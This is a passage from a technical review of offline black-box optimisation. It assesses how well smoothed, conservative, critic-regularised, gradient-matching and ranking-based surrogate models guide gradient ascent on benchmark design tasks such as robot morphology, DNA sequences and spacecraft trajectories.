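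The median designs improved less reliably. With BOSS, the median rose in 23 cases, fell in 24 and did not change in 19. The average change was positive, but it becomes very slightly negative without one large rise, for REINFORCE on D'Kitty (from 0.454 to 0.697). With IGNITE, the median rose in 23 of 44 cases and fell in 15. Most of that gain also comes from D'Kitty, where plain gradient ascent improved from 0.600 to 0.746. This is nearly four standard errors, so it is probably a real effect. BOSS penalises nearly the same quantity but did not reproduce the improvement. Its median for plain gradient ascent on D'Kitty went from 0.616 to 0.583, a change well within the noise.

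Plain gradient ascent is the search most exposed to false optima, so it should benefit most if low weight sensitivity removes them. Its best design improved by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points with IGNITE and by 0.6 to 1.5 with BOSS. On Ant, IGNITE raised the best design's score from 0.303 to 0.320 and BOSS raised it from 0.299 to 0.314, while the best record scored 0.565. The median scores were 0.155 with IGNITE and 0.141 with BOSS. Reducing the surrogate's weight sensitivity therefore does not remove most of what leads gradient ascent to poor designs on this task.

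The way the settings were chosen probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than an engineer could expect on a new task. For IGNITE, Dao and colleagues tried limits c from 0.01 to 0.5 on the Ant and ten-letter DNA tasks and chose 0.1, which gave the best true scores. Limits of 0.01 and 0.05 produced worse designs, which they attribute to the surrogate no longer fitting the records. Very high limits also produced worse designs. For BOSS, they show that a more realistic method, choosing settings by the predictions of a separate conservative surrogate, would have led to the same settings as the true scores.

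The BOSS paper also reports the only measurement of prediction error in this group of experiments. Dao and colleagues trained surrogates on the recorded DNA sequences, then tested them on sequences with higher scores than any in the training set. Surrogates trained with BOSS had a lower root mean squared error on both DNA tasks. This is encouraging, because a surrogate must predict well in that range to guide a search. But the test sequences all had high true scores, and a surrogate can be accurate on those and still give high predictions to poor designs. A search selects designs by their predictions, so the errors on the designs it selects could be much larger than the errors on the test sequences.

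### The nearest test of slope

None of the three papers sets a surrogate's Lipschitz constant with respect to the design to several values and compares the designs that a search finds at each. The closest experiment compares IGNITE with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. A layer's spectral norm can't exceed the square root of the sum of its squared weights, so a strong L2 penalty lowers the product of the layer norms and therefore the upper bound on the Lipschitz constant.

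The L2 penalty had little effect on the best designs from plain gradient ascent, changing their scores by +1.1 on Ant, −0.7 on D'Kitty, +0.2 on eight-letter DNA and −0.4 on ten-letter DNA. An L1 penalty, which is based on the absolute size of the weights, changed them by between −0.8 and +1.0. In the BOSS paper's comparison, both penalties improved on unregularised gradient ascent for superconductors and eight-letter DNA, but by less than BOSS did. Neither paper reports how far the penalties lowered the Lipschitz constant, so these small effects could mean that slope matters little on these tasks or that the penalties hardly changed it.

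## What happens to true scores as the search runs longer

The scores in the ablation experiments come from the end of a fixed-length search. If a smoothed surrogate gives better designs after 300 steps, it may have led the search to an accurate peak, or it may only have slowed the search on its way to a false one. Plotting the true score after every step helps distinguish the two. The optimiser has no access to true scores during the search, but on a benchmark the experimenter can compute them afterwards.

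### A later fall or no fall

Suppose again that the true score equals x up to x = 1 and 2 − x after that. Designs can range from 0 to 3, but the recorded ones all lie between 0 and 1. One surrogate rises with a slope of 1 up to x = 3, and another, trained with its slope capped at 0.5, rises with a slope of 0.5. Plain gradient ascent starts at x = 0.5 with a step size of 0.05, so it moves by 0.05 per step on the first surrogate and by 0.025 on the second.

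| Steps | Design, slope 1 | True score | Design, slope 0.5 | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 3.00 | −1.00 | 3.00 | −1.00 |

Both searches have ended at the same bad design after 100 steps, although the smoother surrogate seems to have solved the problem after 20. The search on the smoother surrogate passes through the same true scores in twice as many steps, and the two curves would coincide if the experimenter plotted true score against distance travelled instead of steps.

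A flat true-score curve can also be misleading. The first search's true score stays at −1 from step 50 because the search has reached the boundary. A stable score is evidence of removal only if it settled near its highest value while the optimiser could still move.

### Plain and conservative surrogates

In 2021, Trabucco and colleagues tested conservative objective models (COMs), surrogates whose training discourages high predictions for designs that a short gradient ascent would reach. On two Design-Bench tasks, they ran gradient ascent on a plain surrogate and on a conservative one, and plotted the best true score in the batch of designs after each step. The plain surrogate led to good designs when the number of steps was hand-picked, but the true scores soon fell as the search continued. The conservative surrogate led to higher true scores, which stayed high.

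The fall in true score with the plain surrogate is good evidence of a false optimum further out. The curve shows the true score of the best design in the batch, so when it drops, every design in the batch is worse than the best one from a few steps earlier. The early rise suggests that the plain surrogate pointed the search in a useful direction at first and became misleading only later, as it would if it extended a real trend too far.

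In the paper's main comparison, the conservative method searches for 50 steps, while the scores for plain gradient ascent come from Design-Bench, where it ran for 200 steps. If the plain surrogate's designs get worse after an early peak, some of the conservative method's advantage may come from stopping sooner.

Some of the stability may also come from a slower search, which delays the decline in true scores. Conservative training lowers the predictions where gradient ascent ends relative to those at the records, which tends to make the path between them less steep. Plain gradient ascent then takes shorter steps, so it covers less distance in the same number of steps. Plotting true scores against distance instead of step count would show how much of the difference remains.

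The protection may also weaken on long runs. During training, Trabucco and colleagues climb for 50 steps from the records to find the designs whose predictions they want to lower. They also run the final search for 50 steps so that it stays in the region where the surrogate is conservative. A search of 500 steps could leave that region, and the training does nothing specific to keep predictions low beyond it.

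A second set of curves, for the Hopper controller and a task of designing 50-letter DNA sequences called UTR, shows the effect of varying τ, a limit on how far the average prediction after a 50-step climb may exceed the average prediction on the records. Trabucco and colleagues found that, within the range they tried, a larger τ made the search more stable. This is hard to explain by conservatism alone, because a larger τ is a looser limit that lets the surrogate rise more as the search leaves the data. One possible explanation is that a very tight limit forces the surrogate to bend sharply just outside the data, which makes the steps of gradient ascent erratic, but the curves don't test this.

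### RoMA after 500 steps

Among methods built on smoothness, the closest experiment is an extended run of RoMA. Yu and colleagues used 300 steps in their main experiments, then plotted the best true score over 500 steps for all six tasks. They report stable performance on every task.

RoMA moves its designs with Adam, which makes this test more demanding in one respect. Adam largely cancels the effect of the slope's size on step length, so smoothing is less able to postpone a fall in the true score by shortening the steps. At RoMA's initial step size of 0.003 for the Ant, another 200 full-length steps would move each of the 60 variables by up to 0.6, for a total distance of up to about 4.6. If the true score stayed flat over that distance, that would be fairly strong evidence against a false trend.

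But under the step-size rule described earlier, RoMA's steps shrink as the predicted score rises above the starting design's score y_0. They reach zero at a gain of Nσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the recorded scores and N is at least 4. Beyond that gain, the formula gives a negative step, which would move the design back toward lower predicted scores.

The table extends the earlier example from 300 steps to 500 and beyond, with N = 4. In that example, the slope is straight and endless, and each full-length step raises the prediction by 0.018σ.

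| Steps | Predicted gain, constant step size | Predicted gain, RoMA's rule | RoMA's step size, share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.4σ | 3.0σ | 26% |
| 500 | 9.0σ | 3.6σ | 10% |
| no limit | no limit | 4.0σ | 0% |

Under RoMA's rule, the last 200 steps add only 0.6σ to the prediction, and an endless run would go only about a third further than the first 300 steps. If the true score falls by half as much as the prediction rises, the extra 200 steps would lower it by 1.8σ with a constant step size but only 0.3σ with RoMA's rule. The longer run therefore adds much less evidence than one would expect from the number of steps.

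Yu and colleagues describe the rule as keeping the search inside a trust region, where the surrogate is still reliable. Their region contains every design with a prediction of at most y_0 + Nσ, however far it is from the data. On a surrogate with a Lipschitz constant of L̂, the search must travel at least 4σ/L̂ to raise the prediction by 4σ. If σ = 1, that minimum distance is 4 units when L̂ = 1 and 40 units when L̂ = 0.1. Smoothing the surrogate therefore lets the search go further from the data before this limit stops it, although the search may run out of steps first.

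An underestimate at the starting design loosens the limit further. RoMA starts from the best recorded designs, and a smoothed surrogate is likely to underestimate their scores because it can't fit the highest values closely. If the prediction starts σ below y_0, the first step is 25 per cent longer than a full-length step, and the prediction can rise by 5σ before the step length reaches zero.

The curves for different settings don't show that smoothing caused the stability. Yu and colleagues plotted 500 steps for four combinations of ε, which limits how far the surrogate's weights can change, and α, which weights the term that holds the prediction steady. The weakest combination cut ε to a fifth and α to a tenth. If the adjustment before each step kept the scores from falling, weakening it should have made them start to fall. Some settings gave lower scores, but Yu and colleagues report no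 decline as the search continued. Smoothing near the records may still have helped, since all four combinations trained with input noise, but they also shared a step-size rule that may explain the stability instead.

None of the RoMA ablations removes that rule. The flat curves could reflect an accurate peak, a false trend that the search stopped climbing, or some of each on different tasks. Repeating the 500 steps at a constant step size on both a smoothed surrogate and an ordinary one would show much more clearly what smoothing contributes.

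### A benchmark for stability

*SOO-Bench* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark mainly concerned with stability over the whole search. Its tasks include planning spacecraft trajectories to Saturn, Mercury and a comet with as little total change of velocity as possible. A formula gives the true score of every trajectory, so the results don't depend on a trained model of the objective. The experimenter can also choose which part of the score range to hide from the optimiser.

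The benchmark's stability measure uses the true score f(x_t) after each of T steps. Write S for the sum of these scores, f_data for the score of the best record, and f_max for the highest score during the search. Two ratios then compare the search with two constant levels:

OI = S / (T × f_data)

SI = S / (T × f_max).

The optimality indicator (OI) is above 1 if the search beats the best record on average. The stability indicator (SI) is close to 1 if the search spends most of its time near its own best score. The combined indicator (SO) is their harmonic mean, 2 × OI × SI / (OI + SI).

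Suppose the best record scores 1.0 and a four-step search scores 1.2, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.3. The sum is 4.0, so OI = 4/4 = 1, SI = 4/6 = 0.67 and SO = 0.8. The same scores in the opposite order also give 0.8, so a search that starts badly and improves gets the same value as one that finds a good design and then loses it. The order of the scores is the most important part of the curve for judging whether a false optimum lies further out.

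The indicator also doesn't show how large an improvement is, so the true scores at different run lengths are more informative. The trajectory scores are negative because lower velocity changes are better. Qian and colleagues therefore can't use the raw ratios, and they measure the areas relative to the best record. Their published values are consistent with a zero point that lies as far below the best record as the method's best score lies above it. With that zero point, OI is always twice SI for a method that beats the record, and SO can't exceed 1.33, however large the improvement. The generative method CbAS never improved on the best record in these trajectory tests, and it scores exactly 1.00 on all three indicators.

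Two of the tested methods use gradient ascent. ARCOO multiplies each step by a factor that shrinks as a second model's risk estimate for the design rises. Tri-mentoring trains three surrogates to correct one another and uses gradient ascent on their average prediction. The table shows both methods' scores when the optimiser is given only the worse half of the data. Qian and colleagues take the best score among 128 designs in each run and average it over eight runs. Scores closer to zero are better.

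| Mission | Best record | ARCOO, 50 steps | ARCOO, 100 | ARCOO, 150 | Tri-mentoring, 50 steps | Tri-mentoring, 100 | Tri-mentoring, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassini 2 | −356.7 | −59.2 | −59.6 | −59.5 | −53.6 | −54.6 | −56.4 |
| Messenger (reduced) | −336.2 | −77.8 | −66.6 | −82.6 | −41.9 | −41.9 | −42.0 |
| Messenger (full) | −496.6 | −130.0 | −147.1 | −144.2 | −116.9 | −126.6 | −120.8 |
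| Rosetta | −168.9 | −52.0 | −56.4 | −57.1 | −59.9 | −66.0 | −66.2 |

Both methods improve greatly on the best record within 50 steps and keep almost all of that improvement. All eight scores are slightly worse after 150 steps than after 50, which hints at a slow decline, but each difference is small compared with the variation between runs. The evidence for a decline is also weaker on easier data, since both methods do marginally better on Cassini 2 after 150 steps than after 50 when the optimiser sees the worse 60 per cent.

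Qian and colleagues report that most algorithms got worse between 100 and 150 steps, and they attribute this to the search entering regions that the data don't cover. In these tests, scores collapsed in evolutionary searches, which repeatedly modify a population of designs and keep those with the best predictions. On Cassini 2, the average score of one such method, CCDDEA, went from −153 after 50 steps to about −2,600 after 100 and −3,700 after 150, far below the best record's −357. Results varied enormously between runs, so a few very bad ones may account for much of the average.

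TTDDEA, another evolutionary method, did even worse on the reduced Messenger mission, averaging below −90,000 at all three run lengths. Its surrogates are radial basis function networks. If their basis functions are bell-shaped, their predictions level off far from the data but can still be far too high for a very bad trajectory. TTDDEA also retrains its surrogates on some of their own predictions, which can reinforce errors, so the shape of the surrogates may not explain the low scores.

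The comparison includes neither RoMA nor any surrogate with a Lipschitz cap. Conservative surrogates appear only in CCOMs, a variant for constrained tasks, which Qian and colleagues describe as fairly stable in some cases but prone to stagnate at poor designs. On the Cassini 1 mission, CCOMs scored −261 after 50 steps, while the best record scored −75. This is weak evidence against conservative training in general, because CCOMs uses a step size of 2√d, where d is the number of design variables. That is 40 times the 0.05√d that Trabucco and colleagues use for continuous tasks such as this one, and steps that long could make almost any surrogate score poorly.

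ARCOO's stable scores help explain RoMA's flat curves, because both methods control step size. ARCOO adjusts it based on estimated risk and RoMA based on the predicted score, but both can stop a search while the surrogate's predictions are still rising. A method can therefore keep true scores steady over 150 steps without smoothing the surrogate.

More recent work on smoothness doesn't necessarily fill this gap. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* trains with a Lipschitz loss but searches mainly by Bayesian optimisation, because exact gradients are hard to compute for designs written as text. A stable result from that search wouldn't show how gradient ascent behaves on the same surrogate after hundreds of steps.

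### Choosing when to stop

If a plain surrogate leads to good designs before bad ones, stopping the search at the right step would avoid the false optimum without any smoothing. But that step is hard to find without the true objective. The predicted score doesn't identify it, because gradient ascent keeps raising the prediction and the last design usually has the highest one. The surrogate's error on held-out records doesn't identify it either, because that error measures accuracy near the data and stays the same however long the search runs.

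In the one-variable example, it is best to stop after 10 steps, at x = 1. If the true score had kept rising to x = 3, it would be best to stop after 50. The records, the surrogate and the path of the search are the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only these can stop at the right step in both. A rule based on worst-case guarantees would stop the search before its first step, because no design has a higher guaranteed score than the best record.

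Researchers fix the number of steps in advance. Trabucco and colleagues use 50 on every task, and Yu and colleagues use 300. Because the number is hard to choose, Qian and colleagues conclude that a method should give good designs throughout the search, so that a poor choice does little harm. This goal is sensible, but whether a method appears to meet it depends heavily on the length of the test, since a method that is stable for 150 steps may still fail at 1,000.

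The same number of steps can also cover very different distances on different tasks. The earlier limit of 2.5 units for a 50-step search with L̂ = 1 used the step size in the main text of the COMs paper, but the step size in the appendix is √d times larger. That raises the limit to about 19 units for the Ant's 60 variables and about 179 for the Hopper controller's 5,126 weights. Two random designs are typically only 11 and 101 units apart on these tasks, so a 50-step search isn't necessarily short.

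Smoothing can make the choice of when to stop somewhat more forgiving. In the example, the search on the steeper surrogate is within 0.1 of the best true score from step 8 to step 12, and the search on the smoother one from step 16 to step 24. The range of good stopping points is twice as wide but comes twice as late, so both surrogates require the same proportional accuracy. An engineer who could guess the right number of steps to within 20 per cent would succeed on either, but one who could only guess to within a factor of two might fail on both.

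An engineer who can build and test several designs at the end can also submit designs from different points along the search. In the example, submitting the designs from steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 would include the best one whether the true score turned down at x = 1 or kept rising to x = 3. But a fixed budget of designs then covers fewer starting points. With 128 designs and five stopping points per search, only about 25 searches fit. Trabucco and colleagues found that on the Hopper task the conservative surrogate came close to its best result with 55 designs, while the plain surrogate needed about twice as many. Dividing the budget would therefore probably hurt the plain surrogate more, even though its results also depend more on the stopping point.

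## Comparison with methods that act on value, distance or direction

A slope limit restricts how steeply a surrogate can rise beyond the data, but it doesn't stop the surrogate from rising in the wrong direction. Other methods act on properties that a slope limit doesn't constrain. Some lower the predictions where a search would end up, some penalise designs far from the data, and some train the surrogate to match the true differences between designs.

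### Lowering predictions where the search goes

Conservative objective models (COMs) add two terms to the usual regression loss. During training, Trabucco and colleagues run gradient ascent from recorded designs on the current surrogate and collect the endpoints. They then adjust the weights to minimise

½ × mean over records of (f̂(x_i) − y_i)² + α × (mean f̂ at endpoints − mean f̂ at records).

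The α term lowers predictions at the endpoints and raises them at the recorded designs. Without that increase, the penalty would lower predictions for those designs too.

Suppose the endpoints of the climbs stay fixed and the surrogate is flexible enough to take any value at a given design. If the climbs end at that design r times as often as it occurs in the data, the loss is smallest when the prediction is y − α(r − 1), where y is the recorded score. With α = 0.2, the prediction is 0.4 below the recorded score if r = 3, and 0.2 above it if no climb ends there, so a conservative surrogate can overestimate the scores of some designs in its own training data. At an endpoint outside the data, only the network's limited flexibility stops the prediction from falling indefinitely. Trabucco and colleagues therefore adjust α automatically to enforce the limit τ described earlier.

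They prove that, with a large enough α, the average prediction at the endpoints is no higher than the average true score there. The proof needs a finite L and an L̂ sufficiently larger than L. It also assumes enough random noise in the endpoints that any design could appear among them, and it relies on neural tangent kernel theory, an idealised account of how very wide networks train. The guarantee covers only the average. A surrogate that is 3 too high at half the endpoints and 3 too low at the other half satisfies it, but an engineer who picks the highest predictions will mostly pick from the overestimated half.

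If the final search takes fewer steps than the climbs in training, the guarantee needs an extra offset that depends on L̂ and on the distance to the training endpoints. By the triangle argument behind the linear error bound, a surrogate that doesn't overestimate an endpoint can still overestimate a design at distance d from it by up to (L + L̂)d. With L = 1, L̂ = 1.5 and d = 2, the offset can be as large as 5. Conservative training thus adds reference points outside the records, but the guarantee weakens with distance from them, as the earlier bound does with distance from the data.

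A tight slope cap also limits how low the surrogate's predictions can be outside the data. If a surrogate with L̂ = 0.5 predicts 1 at a record, it must predict at least 0 at a distance of 2. In the earlier example, the records run from 0 to 1 and the true score turns down at x = 1, reaching −1 at x = 3. The capped surrogate is at least 1 too high there, whatever the value of α. This breaks the lower bound but needn't mislead the search, since gradient ascent still moves back towards the data when the prediction falls from 1 to 0.

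The median designs in the COMs paper show where the method helps and what it costs.

| Task | Best record | Median, plain gradient ascent | Median, COMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.134 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.509 | 0.885 |
| Hopper | 1.000 | 0.092 | 0.375 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.476 | 0.386 |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.439 | 0.609 | 0.497 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.593 | 0.608 |

On the three robot tasks, plain gradient ascent typically ends far below the best record, and COMs recovers a good part of the loss. On superconductors and eight-letter DNA, plain gradient ascent beats the best record, and COMs loses some or all of that gain. Plain gradient ascent ran four times as long as COMs, which may exaggerate the difference on the robot tasks.

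### The objection to smoothing, and evidence from images

Trabucco and colleagues suggest conservative predictions for objectives that are not smooth, where smoothing may fail. On a task like the D'Kitty, a conservative surrogate with no cap on its slope can fall as steeply as the true score, which a smoothed surrogate cannot do. But their proof assumes a finite Lipschitz constant L, so it offers no guarantee for a discontinuous objective.

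In the same passage they acknowledge evidence that robust models reduce overestimation, citing *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). A robust classifier is trained so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image don't alter its answer. Synthesising an image with a classifier means changing the pixels to raise the score for a class, which is much the same as gradient ascent on a surrogate. If the result looks like a member of the class, the high score was justified.

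This evidence is relevant to spikes close to the data, but much less relevant to trends that lead away from the data. A slight change in the pixels rarely changes what a picture shows, so the correct answer is smooth at that scale, unlike the D'Kitty's score. An image synthesiser also succeeds if it produces a dog similar to many in the training set, whereas a design search has to beat every recorded design and so usually has to go beyond what the training data cover.

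### A Lipschitz bound on a critic

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Adversarial Bayesian Optimization for Surrogate Objectives*, apply the Lipschitz bound to a second network, called a source critic, instead of the surrogate. The critic assigns a number c(z) to each design z. They limit its slope to at most K and train it to make the average of c as high as possible on recorded designs and as low as possible on designs the search has proposed.

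The slope limit stops the difference between the two averages from growing indefinitely, which it could otherwise do however close the proposals were to the records. The largest difference possible under the limit, divided by K, equals the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance the proposals would have to move to match the records, using the pairing that makes that average smallest. For example, if the records are spread evenly from 0 to 1, all the proposals are at 3 and K = 1, the best critic is c(x) = −x. Its average is −0.5 on the records and −3 on the proposals, and the difference of 2.5 is the average distance between them.

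The search then maximises f̂(z) under the constraint

c(z) ≥ c̄,

where c̄ is the critic's average over the records. A proposal must therefore look at least as much like the data as an average record does. This is stricter than it sounds. In the example, c̄ = −0.5, so the constraint allows only x ≤ 0.5. It excludes half of the records, including the best one at x = 1.

Because the constraint is hard to enforce directly, Yao and colleagues replace it with a penalty and maximise

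f̂(z) + λ(c(z) − c̄).

They write λ as α/(1 − α) and try 200 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value, they draw random designs from the latent space and take the one where the gradients of the two terms come closest to cancelling, as they would at a maximum. They discard α if the gradients are far from cancelling even for this design. Among the remaining values, they keep the one with the lowest penalised score, since each such score, if calculated exactly, is an upper limit on what the constrained search could achieve. They repeat this as the search proceeds, and retrain the critic after every four batches of proposals.

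With a slope limit of K, the penalty's slope is at most λK, so it can hold back the search only where the surrogate rises more slowly than that. If K = 0.5, λ must be above 2 to counter a trend with a slope of 1, and above 120 to counter a spike with a slope of 60. Smoothing the surrogate would therefore let a much weaker penalty keep the search near the data.

K varies between tasks. Yao and colleagues enforce the bound by keeping every weight of the critic between −0.01 and 0.01, and they use wider layers when the latent space has more variables. If the activations are no steeper than ReLU, the product of the largest possible layer norms is about 0.02 for 32 latent variables and about 4 for 256. The same λ can therefore give a far stronger penalty on one task than on another, which is a good reason to choose λ separately for each task.

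### What the critic added

The paper directly measures the gap between predicted and true scores. One task is to design molecules with a high penalised LogP, a score that rewards water-repelling molecules with few rings. The surrogate's root mean squared error was about 0.24 on the recorded molecules and about 114 on molecules found by Bayesian optimisation without the critic. Elsewhere the paper gives an error of 4.6 for the recorded molecules, but even by that figure the error on the molecules found by the search was about 25 times larger. The best-rated molecule from this search had two rings, while only 2.7 per cent of the recorded molecules had two or more. The surrogate's error on that 2.7 per cent was 25.5, so the search had found a region where the data were sparse and the predictions poor.

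Yao and colleagues compared eleven methods on seven tasks. They scored each method by the true score of the design with the highest prediction, averaged over five runs, which is a harder test than taking the best true score among 128 designs. Adding the critic to Bayesian optimisation improved the average score on six tasks, and the resulting design beat the best record on six. On LogP, the average rose from −65 to 20, compared with 11 for the best record, but the standard deviation of 43 makes that gain uncertain. The average rank across tasks was 2.9 with the critic, 5.1 for COMs, 6.7 for plain gradient ascent and 7.9 for RoMA.

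RoMA, the smoothing method in this comparison, didn't match the best record on any of the seven tasks. Its result on the Branin function is especially informative because that function has only two variables and a known formula. The records are points sampled from a square, with the best 20 per cent removed. The best record scored −13, plain gradient ascent −20 and RoMA −275. Inside the square, scores as low as RoMA's occur only near the worst corner, where the surrogate would have been trained on poor scores. RoMA's search therefore probably left the square, though the paper doesn't report where it ended. COMs scored −3,859, which is impossible inside the square, where no score is below about −308. Neither smoothing nor conservative training appears to have kept the search within the data on this task, at least with the settings used.

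An ablation fixes α instead of adapting it.

| α | LogP | DNA, 8 letters | Fluorescent protein | Average rank, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no critic) | −65.2 | 0.472 | 1.43 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | −28.2 | 0.559 | 1.42 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | −45.6 | 0.601 | 1.43 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 27.6 | 0.696 | 1.88 | 2.7 |
| 1 (critic only) | −4.3 | 0.395 | 3.73 | 4.6 |
| Adaptive | 19.6 | 0.636 | 3.74 | 2.0 |

No fixed value works well everywhere. On the protein task, a search that followed only the critic did as well as the adaptive method, and both beat the best record's 3.53. The improvement there seems to come from staying near the data, and little of it from the surrogate's slope. The ablation doesn't vary K, so it can't show how much the critic's own smoothness matters.

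*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, extends the critic to gradient ascent as well as Bayesian optimisation. The Bayesian version had an average rank of 3.8 when methods proposed one design and 3.0 when they proposed 128, against 5.5 and 4.6 for the next best methods. The two papers use different comparisons, so the change in average rank from 2.9 to 3.8 doesn't mean that the method got worse.

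### Matching the true gradient

A search improves the true score only if the surrogate's gradient points in a useful direction. For a small step of size η, the true score changes by about

η ∇f(x)·∇f̂(x).

If the surrogate's gradient becomes ten times shorter but keeps its direction, a small gradient step changes the true objective by about a tenth as much, with the same sign. Shortening the gradient therefore can't correct a wrong direction on its own.

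Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, bound the damage from a wrong gradient. They compare two searches from the same starting design, one along the true gradient and one along the surrogate's, and measure the difference in true score after T steps. Let G be the largest distance between the two gradients at any design, and let M be the Lipschitz constant of the true gradient, which limits how fast it can change. Then

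difference ≤ TηL(1 + ηM)^(T−1) G.

With L = M = 1 and 50 steps, the bound is about 27G for η = 0.05 and 2.6G for η = 0.02. Hoang and colleagues use a step size of at most 1/T in their experiments, which stops the bound from growing exponentially with T. But with that step size, plain gradient ascent can move a total distance of at most L̂, so the bound is tighter partly because the search covers less distance.

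Smoothing has only a limited effect on G. If the true slope is −1 and the surrogate's is +1, the mismatch is 2. Capping the surrogate's slope at 0.1 reduces the mismatch to 1.1, but the search still goes the wrong way. If the true slope is +1, the same cap increases the mismatch from 0 to 0.9.

A second theorem in the paper includes the surrogate's Lipschitz constant, L̂, and gives a tighter bound when L̂ is small enough. Even if the surrogate's predictions are perfect, the bound is tighter only when L̂ is below ηL. With L = 1 and η = 0.02, L̂ must be below 0.02, and a 50-step search then moves less than 0.02 units. The theorem therefore gives little reason to smooth a surrogate used to find new designs.

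The training method, MATCH-OPT, tries to match gradients that nobody has measured. It uses the fact that the difference in true score between two records equals the true slope integrated along the straight line between them. For records x and x′, the loss is

(y′ − y − ∫₀¹ (x′ − x)·∇f̂(x + t(x′ − x)) dt)².

Hoang and colleagues divide the records into bands by score and pick one record from each band to form a path of rising scores. They apply this loss to neighbouring records on the path and add the usual regression loss.

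However, the integral of the surrogate's slope along the line from x to x′ is f̂(x′) − f̂(x). Apart from the error introduced by approximating this integral with five intervals, the loss is therefore the squared error in the predicted difference between two records. Without that error, any surrogate that fits every record exactly has zero loss, whatever its slope elsewhere. In the example with records from 0 to 1, f̂(x) = x matches every difference, but its slope has the wrong sign beyond x = 1. MATCH-OPT may give better gradients where several surrogates fit the records, but it can't detect a change in the sign of the true slope outside the range of the records.

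The paper's synthetic test doesn't address this problem. Hoang and colleagues trained surrogates on the Shekel function, a standard test function with several peaks, using four normally distributed variables with a variance of 1. They measured gradient errors on 1,000 test designs drawn with a variance of 1, 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1. MATCH-OPT and ordinary regression had similar errors at a variance of 1, but MATCH-OPT's were much smaller at lower variances. Hoang and colleagues call the low-variance designs out of distribution, but these designs lie closer to the centre of the training data. The typical distance from the centre is about 2 units for a training design and about 0.6 for a test design with a variance of 0.1. The test shows that MATCH-OPT gives better gradients in the middle of the data, where a search is least likely to go wrong.

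### Smoothness, value and direction on the same tasks

Hoang and colleagues also ran plain gradient ascent, RoMA, COMs and MATCH-OPT on six Design-Bench tasks, with the same network architecture and four runs per task. The table gives the best of 128 designs, with the median in brackets.

| Task | Plain gradient ascent | RoMA | COMs | MATCH-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.271 (0.130) | 0.832 (0.448) | 0.885 (0.557) | 0.931 (0.611) |
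| D'Kitty | 0.895 (0.742) | 0.880 (0.760) | 0.953 (0.879) | 0.957 (0.887) |
| Hopper | 0.780 (0.089) | 2.026 (0.370) | 2.270 (0.379) | 1.572 (0.393) |
| Superconductor | 0.699 (0.641) | 0.704 (0.420) | 0.565 (0.414) | 0.732 (0.439) |
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.954 (0.510) | 0.664 (0.560) | 0.968 (0.652) | 0.977 (0.594) |
| DNA, 10 letters | 0.966 (0.794) | 0.820 (0.780) | 0.873 (0.606) | 0.924 (0.720) |

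On Ant, RoMA, COMs and MATCH-OPT all do far better than plain gradient ascent, but only MATCH-OPT's median beats the best record's score of 0.565. RoMA's median improves less than the other two, as would be expected if smoothing removed only some false optima. However, the methods also use different search procedures, so smoothness may not be the reason.

RoMA's score on Ant also differs between papers. Its best design scored 0.574 in Dao and colleagues' comparison, described earlier, and 0.832 here. That difference is larger than any between the three remedies in this row.

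On superconductors and ten-letter DNA, the median design from plain gradient ascent beats all three remedies. COMs had a similar drawback in its own paper. When the surrogate's trend is mostly right, a method that discounts or reshapes it can miss real improvements.

### Learning to rank designs

Lyu and colleagues consider correct ranking more important than accurate prediction, so they judge a surrogate by its ranking error, the probability that it ranks a near-optimal design no higher than a clearly worse one. Their bound on this error includes a Lipschitz constant for the ranking loss, multiplied by terms that include the average distance from near-optimal designs to the data. A smoother surrogate lowers the constant but doesn't change that distance.

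Their method, distribution-aware ranking (DAR), treats the top 20 per cent of records as near-optimal. Nine out of ten training pairs consist of one design from this group and one from the rest, and the others come entirely from the top group. For a better design x and a worse one x′, the loss is

max(0, 0.4 − (f̂(x) − f̂(x′))).

The loss reaches zero when the surrogate separates the two predictions by at least 0.4. For designs 0.1 apart, this requires a slope of at least 4, so a tight Lipschitz cap would conflict with learning to rank close neighbours.

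After training, Lyu and colleagues rescale the predictions to a standard deviation of 1 over the records, then run gradient ascent. This rescaling would partly undo any cap on slope applied during training. If the original predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2, it makes every slope five times as steep.

Their Branin experiment shows that a surrogate can be too smooth. They trained surrogates on the worst 60 per cent of designs. The surrogate trained with squared error was smooth and flat and missed high-scoring regions, while DAR's recovered all three true peaks. The ranking error still grew with distance from the data for every method tested, including DAR.

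Among seven methods compared on five Design-Bench tasks, DAR had the best average rank, 1.6, and MATCH-OPT had 4.0. The two scored similarly on the robot tasks (0.941 for DAR and 0.933 for MATCH-OPT on Ant, 0.959 and 0.952 on D'Kitty), but DAR led by more on eight-letter DNA (0.988 to 0.824). These results come from a table of methods published since 2024, which doesn't include COMs or RoMA.

The theoretical case for ranking over regression is weaker than Lyu and colleagues suggest. Their bound for ranking includes a term for the difference between the training data and near-optimal designs, but their bound for regression omits it, so the two aren't directly comparable. They also acknowledge that a search can fail on a correctly ranked surrogate if the surface isn't smooth enough or the gradients are unstable, so smoothness may still help a ranking surrogate by making its peaks easier to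 reach.

### Adding a penalty to a smooth surrogate

As their papers describe them, COMs, the source critic, MATCH-OPT and DAR don't cap the surrogate's slope with respect to the design, so their scores can't show what a cap would add. The nearest evidence is the earlier test of IGNITE on conservative surrogates, where adding IGNITE slightly worsened the best designs on both DNA tasks. However, IGNITE acts on the surrogate's sensitivity to changes in its weights, not directly on its smoothness with respect to the design.

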